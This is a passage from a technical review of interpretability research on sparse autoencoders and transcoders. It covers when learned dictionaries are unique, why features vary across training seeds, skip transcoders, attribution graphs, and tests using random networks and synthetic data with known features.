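The factor of two comes from comparing two descriptions of the same activation vector, each using at most k directions. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. If no group that small can cancel, the two descriptions must be the same, so the latent activations are unique for a given dictionary. For the dictionary itself to be unique, apart from order and scale, the data must also contain enough different combinations of directions.

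In the plane, the three directions of A add up to zero, so the spark is 3. The condition fails for k = 2, which requires a spark of at least 5, but holds for k = 1. If every point lay exactly on one of A's three directions, one active latent would be enough with A but not with B, so A and B would no longer be tied.

It is unclear whether real SAEs meet the condition. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible because it generally means checking an astronomical number of groups. According to Wang and colleagues, Song and colleagues proved that a TopK SAE meets the condition if it has exact sparsity and no reconstruction error. But SAEs trained on language models always leave some reconstruction error.

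Nelson and colleagues point out a further obstacle, which is that trained SAEs often contain pairs of latents with almost opposite directions. Two exactly opposite latents cancel each other, which gives a spark of 2. An almost opposite pair can pass the test, but a small error in the activations can then change the description a great deal.

They proved two results about this. The first is that learning the same dictionary isn't always enough. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has a rival that reconstructs the data within the same error limit but activates different latents on some inputs. The second gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree on both their dictionaries and their activations. The main one is a more demanding relative of the spark condition:

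(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here z is a list of latent activations, Dz is the vector they produce, and δ is a small number. The inequality means that active directions neither cancel nor reinforce each other much. The classical version has to hold for every group of latents. Nelson and colleagues need it only for the groups formed by combining the active latents of two inputs from the data, which makes it possible to estimate. They also assume that latents occur in varied combinations and that the reconstruction error is small on practically every input. As that error shrinks to zero, so does the difference between the two SAEs. This guarantee is useful, but its limit on disagreement loosens as the error grows, and real SAEs still have a fair amount of error.

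### A synthetic test with features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this kind of ambiguity could produce the pattern they had seen in GPT-2, where unstable features occupy much the same region in each run. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and the other 20 lying in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs on this data with several seeds.

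The 80 general features returned in almost every run and closely matched the true directions. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions much less well. This is expected from the spark condition. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of the whole dictionary is at most 3, far below the 17 needed when eight features are active. The region occupied by the unstable latents was still more similar across runs than expected by chance. The same split between stable and unstable features appeared with other values of k and with regions of other sizes.

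However, rotation within the plane can't fully explain the mismatches even here. With a cut-off of 0.7, a latent in the plane matches any direction in the plane within about 45 degrees on either side, which covers a quarter of the circle. If each run had several latents in the plane, nearly all of them would find a match. A match rate of 0.25 suggests that many of the unstable latents point partly out of the plane, mixing in other features.

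The SAEs also failed to use evidence in the data that pointed to the true features in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues took data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of the other latents. The remainders clustered around the true features, and the cluster centres matched those features much better than the SAE's own latents had. The method isn't practical for real models, because it requires knowing how many features to look for, and using the new directions didn't improve the SAE's reconstruction.

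Features confined to a small region are therefore enough to cause this kind of seed dependence, though they needn't be its cause in GPT-2.

### Concepts that form curves

A related possibility is that some concepts aren't single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that activations in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours lie along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. Days of the week form a loop. Gradually moving the activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's predictions smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the shape.

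An SAE can represent a curve in different ways. In the most compact, called capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the curve, and their activations vary along the curve. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, and few are active together. In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges are active at once. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, a plain-language account from the interpretability company behind this work, compares the latents to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant.

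Which of these happens depends on sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic mixtures of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs shattered the shapes when very few latents were active, captured them best with about four, and diluted them with more. On Llama, none of the five types of SAE achieved compact capture. Reconstructing a curve well took many more latents than the curve had dimensions. Most SAEs represented calendar years with some latents for the final digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

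There are many ways to divide a loop into overlapping stretches, much as there are to place three directions in a plane. Bhalla and colleagues argue that seed dependence follows from this. If so, disagreement between runs would prove that single latents are the wrong thing to compare, because only the whole group corresponds to the concept. In their tests, decoder similarity failed to identify which latents belonged to the same curve, but patterns of joint activity identified them fairly clearly.

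This is a plausible explanation, but their main experiments vary the type of SAE and the sparsity, not the seed. Evidence that groups of latents from different runs cover the same curves would support it much more strongly. Curves also don't rule out a unique list of directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) shows that ordinary one-dimensional features can produce curved shapes if their activations are correlated, and that small sets of SAE latents reproduce such shapes for dates and colours.

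### Concepts at several levels

A dictionary can have a latent for labradors, dogs or animals, and the activations may not make any one of these levels the right one. As SAEs get larger, a broad latent is often replaced by several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE it split into three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

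Feature absorption is a less obvious form of the same thing. Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 for latents that detect a word's first letter. A latent for words starting with S may be active on most such words but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" already includes the "starts with S" direction. Training for sparsity encourages this because it saves one active latent whenever the word appears. The general latent is then left with gaps that someone reading its explanation wouldn't expect.

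Dorrell showed that an L1 penalty makes this unavoidable in an ideal solution. If a "labrador" latent is active only when a "dog" latent is also active, some small change to the dictionary always lowers the loss, unless the two latents point in exactly the same direction. Splitting and absorption both remove this overlap by making the latents active on different inputs. An L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 fitted the prediction, with no violations among 14 million pairs of well-used latents, but violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to code or to French and German text. The lack of nested latents in a dictionary therefore comes from the training objective and is not evidence that the model lacks nested concepts.

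Leask and colleagues tested whether latents can be broken into smaller parts. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a first SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each decoder vector. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E.

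To check that the parts made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations, and replacing them with the nearest of those latents made the meta-SAE's reconstruction only slightly worse.

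This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs are combinations of concepts that smaller SAEs represent with separate latents. But the breakdown is far from complete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors. The part of the Einstein latent that it didn't explain may well be specific to Einstein.

If runs disagree for this reason, one may have a latent for Einstein while another combines "scientist" and "German". Both could be accurate, and the disagreement would show only that no level of detail is privileged. But splitting and absorption are probably not the main cause of seed dependence. Dorrell derived them for SAEs with an L1 penalty, and those were the most stable SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. Latents that split from one parent should also point in similar directions, yet Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours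 in the same dictionary recurred across runs more often than isolated ones. Still, many unstable features concern the first letters of words, where Chanin and colleagues studied absorption, so absorption may explain some of them.

### What the theory of atomic features predicts

Despite this disagreement, Peng and colleagues argue that a unique list of features exists. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features from a list of M, that the feature directions are distinct enough for the active features to be recoverable, and that features occur in all combinations of K. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other suitable dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active entries, and that a shorter dictionary would need at least twice as many active entries on some inputs. They call the features on this list atomic.

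Real SAEs are too small and only approximate, so they also proved a result for that case, which they call the recovery principle. An SAE with m latents recovers a feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries leave less outside, so they recover rarer features. The result applies to any dictionary whose loss is within a fixed factor of the best possible, whatever its seed. It assumes that the SAE allows the correct number of active latents and that no two features always occur together. Peng and colleagues also published versions of their proofs for the proof checker Lean.

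The guarantee covers relatively few features. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features covered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. For 16,384 latents, that is 128 times some constant. SAEs recovered far more features than this in simulations.

They derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from 90 million texts and again used a similarity cut-off of 0.7.

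The theory predicts that latents in small SAEs will persist in all larger ones. About 70% of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger SAEs. The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features common to both. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across different sets of text, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

The most distinctive prediction is that a broad feature lost to splitting should return once the SAE is large enough. If an SAE has room for only one latent for pets, it will learn a general pet latent. With room for two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general latent disappears. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". Peng and colleagues found this pattern in a general latent for words starting with "a", which became less accurate as the SAE grew, then recovered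 at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, which suggests that much splitting comes from excessive sparsity.

This result and Dorrell's, that nested features can't survive, appear to conflict because the two studies use different objectives. Merging two active latents into one always reduces an L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents at the correct value and don't penalize their use.

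The persistence results are hard to explain if dictionaries are largely arbitrary, but they come from comparing dictionaries of different sizes on embedding models, not different seeds on language-model layers. They are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less, since a large SAE can include a small one's features and still add many latents that other runs don't reproduce.

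Existing seed experiments fit the theory less well. If all runs recover the most common features, they should differ mainly in the rare ones. But Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that were active quite often, and Lim and colleagues found that frequency barely predicted stability. Peng and colleagues could reply that those SAEs used the wrong sparsity, or that the unmatched latents are mixtures of atomic features, like "pet and dog". If either reply is right, raising k towards the correct value in a large dictionary should make the frequent but unmatched latents disappear. The evidence so far points the other way, since every increase in k from 32 to 80 made the dictionary less stable in the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2.

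## Skip transcoders and their interpretability scores

Most of the evidence so far comes from SAEs. In January 2025, the same month as the seed experiment, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose reported a more encouraging result about transcoders. Language models explained transcoder latents more accurately than SAE latents, and adding a linear connection from a transcoder's input to its output improved the reconstruction without making the latents harder to explain. Transcoders have since become a standard tool for tracing circuits. But a high interpretability score doesn't show that the model uses a latent, and the part of the layer's output computed by the linear connection is left unexplained.

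### A linear path beside the latents

A skip transcoder is a transcoder with one more matrix, W_skip:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC_skip(x) = W_dec z + W_skip x + b_dec

As before, x is the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output. The latent activations z are sparse, but W_skip acts on the whole input vector for every token. W_dec and W_skip both start at zero, so an untrained skip transcoder, like a plain one, gives the same output for every input. The sparse and skip parts are then trained together. Pythia 160M's vectors have 768 dimensions, so W_skip has about 590,000 entries, roughly 1% of the weights in a transcoder with 32,768 latents.

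The argument for adding it concerns rank, the number of independent directions in which a linear map's output can vary. Take all the inputs on which the same k latents are active. On those inputs, a plain transcoder is a linear map plus a constant:

TC(x) = (Σᵢ dᵢeᵢᵀ) x + constant

The sum is over the active latents, where eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder vectors of latent i. Each term dᵢeᵢᵀ turns any input into a multiple of dᵢ, so it has rank one, and the sum of k terms has rank at most k. With k = 32, the transcoder responds to small changes in its input along at most 32 of the 768 dimensions, unless the changes alter which latents are active.

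A ReLU MLP is also linear while the same neurons stay active, but far more of them are active at once, so the linear map can have a much higher rank. Pythia's MLPs use a smoother function than ReLU and are never exactly linear, but the same reasoning applies to how they respond to small changes in their input.

An extreme case is an MLP that doubles its input. A plain transcoder could only approximate this by switching between many different sets of latents, and those latents would reflect the distribution of inputs more than the layer. A skip transcoder could set W_skip to twice the identity matrix and use no latents.

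The skip solves only part of the rank problem, because W_skip is the same for every input. If two inputs activate different sets of latents, their linear maps differ by a matrix of rank at most 2k (64 in this example), with or without the skip. A skip transcoder would therefore still be unable to match a layer whose high-rank behaviour changes a lot from one input to another.

Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) replaces an MLP with many small full-rank linear sublayers, only a few of which are active on any token. At a given sparsity, this design was significantly more accurate than both plain and skip transcoders, and its interpretability scores were competitive. But a full-rank matrix gives a reader much more to understand than a single decoder vector, so two explanations with the same number of active units may not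 be equally simple. A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses sparsely active low-rank transforms, which fall between the two in complexity.

The skip also makes it possible to convert an MLP's transcoder into one for the residual stream. The MLP adds its output to the residual stream h, giving h + MLP(h). Replacing MLP(h) with the skip transcoder's output gives

h + MLP(h) ≈ W_dec z + (W_skip + I) h + b_dec

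where I is the identity matrix. Adding I to W_skip is therefore enough, with no retraining and no change to the latents. A plain transcoder has nowhere to put the identity, which has rank 768. The formula assumes that the MLP receives h itself. Many models rescale h first, and the identity then has to act on the vector from before the rescaling.

### EleutherAI's comparison

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on several open language models, including Pythia 160M. Within each comparison, all three had the same number of latents, the same k and the same 8 billion tokens of training text. Llama 3.1 70B scored about 500 latents from each. These are the results for Pythia 160M with k = 32:

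| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing score | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Increase in cross-entropy loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The grader was wrong on 25.4% of its judgments for the SAE and 14.6% for the plain transcoder, a large difference. The one-point gap between the plain and skip transcoders is too small to mean much with about 500 latents each.

The researchers compared the three dictionaries on a trade-off curve of interpretability against loss, without tuning them to reconstruct equally well. A dictionary could therefore get better explanations by leaving out whatever is hard to explain. This may partly explain the plain transcoder's interpretability scores, since it damaged the model's predictions more than the SAE did in both of the settings reported for Pythia 160M. It is less likely to explain the skip transcoder's scores, because the skip transcoder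 did better than the SAE on both interpretability and loss.

However, the skip transcoder's better explanations and better loss come from different parts of it. The fuzzing score covers only the latents, while the loss also reflects W_skip, which the score leaves out. The plain transcoder scored almost as well on fuzzing, so the better explanations come from predicting the MLP's output from its input, while the better loss comes from the skip connection. No dictionary in the table has easily explained latents that, on their own, reconstruct better than the SAE does.

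The SAEs in this comparison were trained on MLP outputs, so all three methods had the same target. Many researchers train SAEs on the residual stream instead, and the result doesn't show that transcoders are easier to interpret than those SAEs.

Even when size, k and data are matched, the transcoder's encoder receives the MLP's input, while the SAE's encoder receives its output. This could affect the score, which depends on when a latent is active, because the encoder determines that. Part of the gap could therefore exist because describable directions are easier to find in the input, whatever the decoder does with them. An SAE trained on the MLP's input would be a useful control. If it scored as high as the transcoder, the advantage would come from where the encoder is placed and not from modelling the layer's computation.

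Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose also used two tests from SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can identify a known property of a text, such as its language. The other test measures feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some cases that a more specific latent covers. The three kinds of dictionary were nearly tied on both tests. The large gain in fuzzing scores didn't come with a similar gain in finding known concepts or in avoiding absorption, one of the best-known faults of SAEs.

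### Mixed results on reconstruction

Other comparisons have given conflicting results on whether plain transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs as well as SAEs do. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts two from 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and that the gap widened in larger models. Lieberum and colleagues compared them in six layers of Gemma 2 2B and found that transcoders did worse in all six.

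Lieberum and colleagues suggested several reasons. Gemma 2, unlike GPT-2, has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate functions of the input. The team also used JumpReLU, which seemed to help SAEs more than transcoders, and other recent improvements in training may also have favoured SAEs. If so, some of the SAEs' advantage comes from the years researchers have spent improving them.

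*DifFRACT* (2026) found that transcoders had comparable or modestly lower errors than SAEs at matched sparsity on the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. It tested the image and text streams separately in three blocks, training three transcoders and three SAEs with the same architecture and training setup in each of the six cases.

These results don't support a general ranking of SAEs and transcoders. SAEs sometimes reconstruct better, which is unsurprising because transcoders have the harder training task. The skip connection reliably narrows the gap, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) gives this as a reason for concentrating on skip transcoders in its experiments. But better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean finding the right units. In a small model built with known units, *Sparse Transformer* found that transcoders recovered those units better than SAEs in every configuration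 tested.

### High scores on random networks

Even if transcoder latents are easier to explain, they may not be closer to the model's own features. Heap and colleagues tested whether similar interpretability scores could be used to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also made three random versions of each model. The first had the model's original weights from before training. In the second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was like the second but kept the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

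Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents from each SAE and graded the explanations, mainly by fuzzing, as in EleutherAI's comparison. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance was often similar too. The scores fall when the input has no consistent structure, so they do measure something, but a high score doesn't require a trained network.

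A random network can produce readable latents because it passes on the structure of its input. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties of the text and D gives each property a direction. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD) z

The directions have changed, but the list z is the same and just as sparse. An SAE can recover much of z at a later layer even if W is random. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random MLP's outputs look sparser than its inputs. They left open which of the two effects explains the results on Pythia.

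The latents weren't really alike, though. Heap and colleagues measured how specific each latent was to particular tokens by using entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, over the passages that activate it most. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3, using base-2 logarithms. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits with later layers representing more abstract properties. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise like this. Many of their latents detected only one word or a few, and such latents are easy to explain.

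This doesn't make EleutherAI's result an artefact. Heap and colleagues studied residual-stream SAEs, not transcoders, and Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared dictionaries trained on the same model, so the difference between 74.6% and 85.4% still needs an explanation. The scores may also be more informative for a model as small as Pythia 160M, because Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in the smaller models they tested. They don't claim that SAEs learn as much from random models as from trained ones.

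But a higher score is weak evidence that a latent better reflects the model's own features. For example, a transcoder could score higher by learning more single-token latents, which would be visible if entropy were reported next to the fuzzing score. Another check is to repeat the comparison on a random network. If transcoders beat SAEs there by a similar margin, the margin would have little to do with what the model learned.

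What transcoders learn also depends partly on the random seed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents match individual neurons, while the others vary more from seed to seed.

### Why researchers trace circuits with transcoders

Transcoders are probably popular more because they are useful for tracing circuits than because of these scores. Dunefsky and colleagues had shown that transcoders make it easy to calculate the direct influence of one latent on another.

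Ameisen and colleagues used this to build attribution graphs, which map the steps leading to a model's prediction on one prompt. They freeze the remaining nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take on that prompt: where attention looks, and how much the model rescales its vectors. The direct effect of latent s on a later latent t is then

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the linear paths between them, including those that run through attention. Adding up all the effects on a latent gives exactly its value before its threshold. On a prompt that asked for the acronym of an invented organization, the "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph had three main paths. Each led from one of the last three words, through latents for saying its first letter, to the answer "DAG".

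Their graphs use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent receives its input at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(m→ℓ) z(m), summed over layers m from 1 to ℓ

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ and z(m) contains the latent activations at layer m. The cross-layer design shortens the graphs because models often repeat or strengthen the same signal over several layers. For a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer version needed only latents at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model does strengthen the signal step by step, the graph leaves that out.

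When the cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were moderately hard, since Ameisen and colleagues had kept only those that the model got right with less than 80% confidence. To make the outputs match on an individual prompt, they added correction terms, which appear in the prompt's graph as error nodes, with their origin unexplained. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware disguised by odd spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace why the model refused.

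The corrected version also responds differently from the model when researchers make the same change to both. One layer after the change, its effects in the corrected version and in the model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew over later layers. Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps.

Other researchers took up the method quickly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of open models. Its first version used per-layer transcoders, including those from the first Gemma Scope. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also used per-layer transcoders, with 163,840 latents per layer, to study planning in the Qwen-3 models. This kind of analysis relies on the linear influence between latents, which doesn't require a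 skip connection.

### What the linear path leaves unexplained

A skip's effect on the graphs is less clear than its effect on reconstruction. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, tested this in their 2025 review *The Circuits Research Landscape*. They trained several types of transcoder on GPT-2 and compared their replacement scores on 260 prompts. A graph's replacement score is the share of the influence on the model's output that it traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes.

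At the same sparsity, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain transcoders, but their replacement scores were no better and usually slightly worse, except when very few latents were active. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders did better than plain ones overall, but not as well as cross-layer transcoders.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip passes on errors from earlier layers. Suppose the input to a layer is f + ε, where f is the part that earlier latents and the prompt account for and ε is what earlier transcoders missed. The skip's output is

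W_skip(f + ε) = W_skip f + W_skip ε

Both terms can lower the reconstruction error by helping to match the MLP's real output. But the second term's contribution comes from something nobody has explained, and the replacement score does not count it. A transcoder can therefore reconstruct a layer better without explaining more of the model.

Fine-tuning had a similar result. Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of skip transcoders further so that GPT-2's predictions would change less when the whole set replaced its MLPs. The difference in predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. When Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLPs with a small set of the MLPs' own neurons, extra terms such as a skip improved reconstruction but brought the model's predictions no closer to the original ones.

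The skip also changes what a latent means. A latent now describes only how the layer's response to a certain input differs from W_skip's output. If the layer amplifies a direction for French text in proportion to its strength in the input, W_skip can do this alone, and the dictionary may contain no latent for French.

The boundary between the two parts isn't always meaningful, either. A latent that is active on every token contributes

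d(e·x + b) = (deᵀ)x + bd

where e and d are its encoder and decoder vectors and b is its offset. The first term could move into W_skip and the second into b_dec without changing the output at all, and this would free one of the k places for another latent. Latents that are active on nearly every token could move there with only a small error. Training therefore has a good reason to put frequent, roughly linear behaviour where nobody will look for it.

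This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features. If a skip transcoder has no latent for deception, the layer could still be passing on or amplifying a deception signal through the linear path. Researchers can reduce the problem by tracing particular signals through W_skip. If an earlier latent has decoder vector d and a later one has encoder vector e, the direct effect of the first on the second through the skip is eᵀW_skip d, which is as easy to calculate as the effect along any other linear path. Researchers could also report how much of the MLP's output W_skip accounts for alone. Without that figure, it is hard to tell from good explained variance and a high fuzzing score how much of the output the latents account for.

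### Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's second collection of dictionaries, lets researchers compare transcoders with and without skips. The collection, released in December 2025, includes JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models.

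McDougall and colleagues give two reasons for the skips. First, MLPs may behave partly linearly, and a skip can represent that part without using latents. The second reason is cross-layer superposition, in which the model spreads one feature over several layers. A layer may then mostly carry an existing feature forward, perhaps in a rotated form. They argue that a linear map represents this more faithfully and leaves the decoder to represent what is new or nonlinear.

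Their measurements support the practical case better than the claim about faithfulness. At the same sparsity, the skip reduced the unexplained variance for both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. This is nearly guaranteed, because a skip transcoder with W_skip set to zero is a plain transcoder, so with good training it should never do worse. In attribution graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" on the 1-billion-parameter chat model, adding skips meant that fewer latents accounted for a given share of the influence on the answer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it is only one prompt, and the graph may need fewer latents because the linear path does more of the computation.

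McDougall and colleagues didn't test whether the skip made the graphs better at predicting the effects of interventions, which would be more direct evidence of faithfulness. The interpretability scores they plot are for residual-stream SAEs, so they aren't evidence for or against EleutherAI's finding that latents are just as easy to explain with a skip as without one.

For selected layers, the collection also includes SAEs and transcoders trained with extra random seeds, at one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. Researchers can therefore compare seeds for both on the same models without training their own dictionaries. This wasn't possible with the first Gemma Scope because its dictionaries shared a seed.

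## Tests in which the correct features are known

Neither agreement between runs nor a clear explanation shows that a latent is correct. Wang and colleagues saw in synthetic data that two runs can share the same mistakes, and Heap and colleagues found that even a random network can yield latents with clear explanations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) adds that a score can be the same every time and still measure the wrong thing.

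Some researchers have created tests in which they know the correct features, either by planting features in synthetic data or by training a language model whose units they can read from its weights. SAEs have done fairly badly in these tests. Transcoders did better than SAEs in the one direct comparison on a language model, but were still far from perfect.

### Planted features in synthetic data

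In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so none could fail because either number was too low.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

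Ambiguity in the data can't easily explain this. Random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 101, and uniqueness with 20 active features requires only a spark above 40. But the SAEs were far from describing the data exactly, and the test is hard for a simple encoder. By a rough calculation, if an encoder measured each feature along its own direction, interference would make about 40 inactive features look stronger than a typical active one.

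The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they probably are in real models. The most common was active on about one sample in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so the SAEs captured a larger share of feature activations than of features. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, 7% to 9% of the features would account for 50% to 60% of all activations, and TopK's 43% for nearly 99%. That may be enough to describe typical text, but a complete list would need the rare features too.

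### Correlated and nested features

The features in that test were independent of each other, which is unlikely to be true of real features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, made some of them correlated, and arranged most of them in trees, where a feature such as "dog" can be active only if "animal" is. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for real models.

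None of the five types of SAE recovered the features perfectly. The researchers also measured how well each latent detected its closest true feature, using the F1 score. Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs, which had no labels, didn't fully separate it.

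Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and their training, because every feature in this data is a direction. The design does rule out nonlinear features as the cause. However, an SAE with a quarter of the necessary latents can often lower its error by mixing features, so training didn't favor perfect recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this but argue that a good method should recover features cleanly even with too few latents.

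They also found that a Matching Pursuit SAE explained the most variance of the five types but recovered features poorly. This type chooses its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, it explained even more variance but recovered the features less well. It seems to have reduced its error by using accidental overlaps between features. Something similar might explain why Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction on Pythia but the lowest agreement between runs.

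These tests haven't settled which type of SAE is best. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four types on the SynthSAEBench data with k = 20, TopK had an average similarity of 0.644 to the true features and Matryoshka had the lowest, at 0.309. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the reverse of what Korznikov and colleagues found. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, and either difference could have contributed to the disagreement.

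Synthetic data can also test the benchmarks that researchers use on real models. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether those with higher benchmark scores had recovered the features better. In the simplest sparse probing tasks, almost all the SAEs had an accuracy above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Eleven of the SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary on another benchmark, which measures how well removing latents corrects a deliberately biased classifier. Chanin couldn't check explanation scores this way, because synthetic features don't correspond to any text.

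### SAEs with parts fixed at random

Korznikov and colleagues took a different approach to real activations. They couldn't know which latents were correct, but they could make SAEs that were unable to learn properly and see whether the usual scores dropped. They trained three such handicapped versions on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents:

- The first had a decoder fixed at random directions, drawn to vary in the same way as the real activations.
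- The second could adjust its decoder vectors, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- The third had fixed random encoder vectors and learned only its thresholds and decoder.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
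|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test swaps latent activations between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo. Its score is the average of how often the intended fact, such as the country, changes and how often other facts stay the same. The version with a nearly fixed decoder also had an explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training.

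No single baseline matched fully trained SAEs on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match them is too strong. The fixed decoder came closest on probing and the nearly fixed one on editing. Across three layers in two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But the margins were often small, and if a score barely falls when most of the decoder is random, a high score is poor evidence that the decoder contains the model's features.

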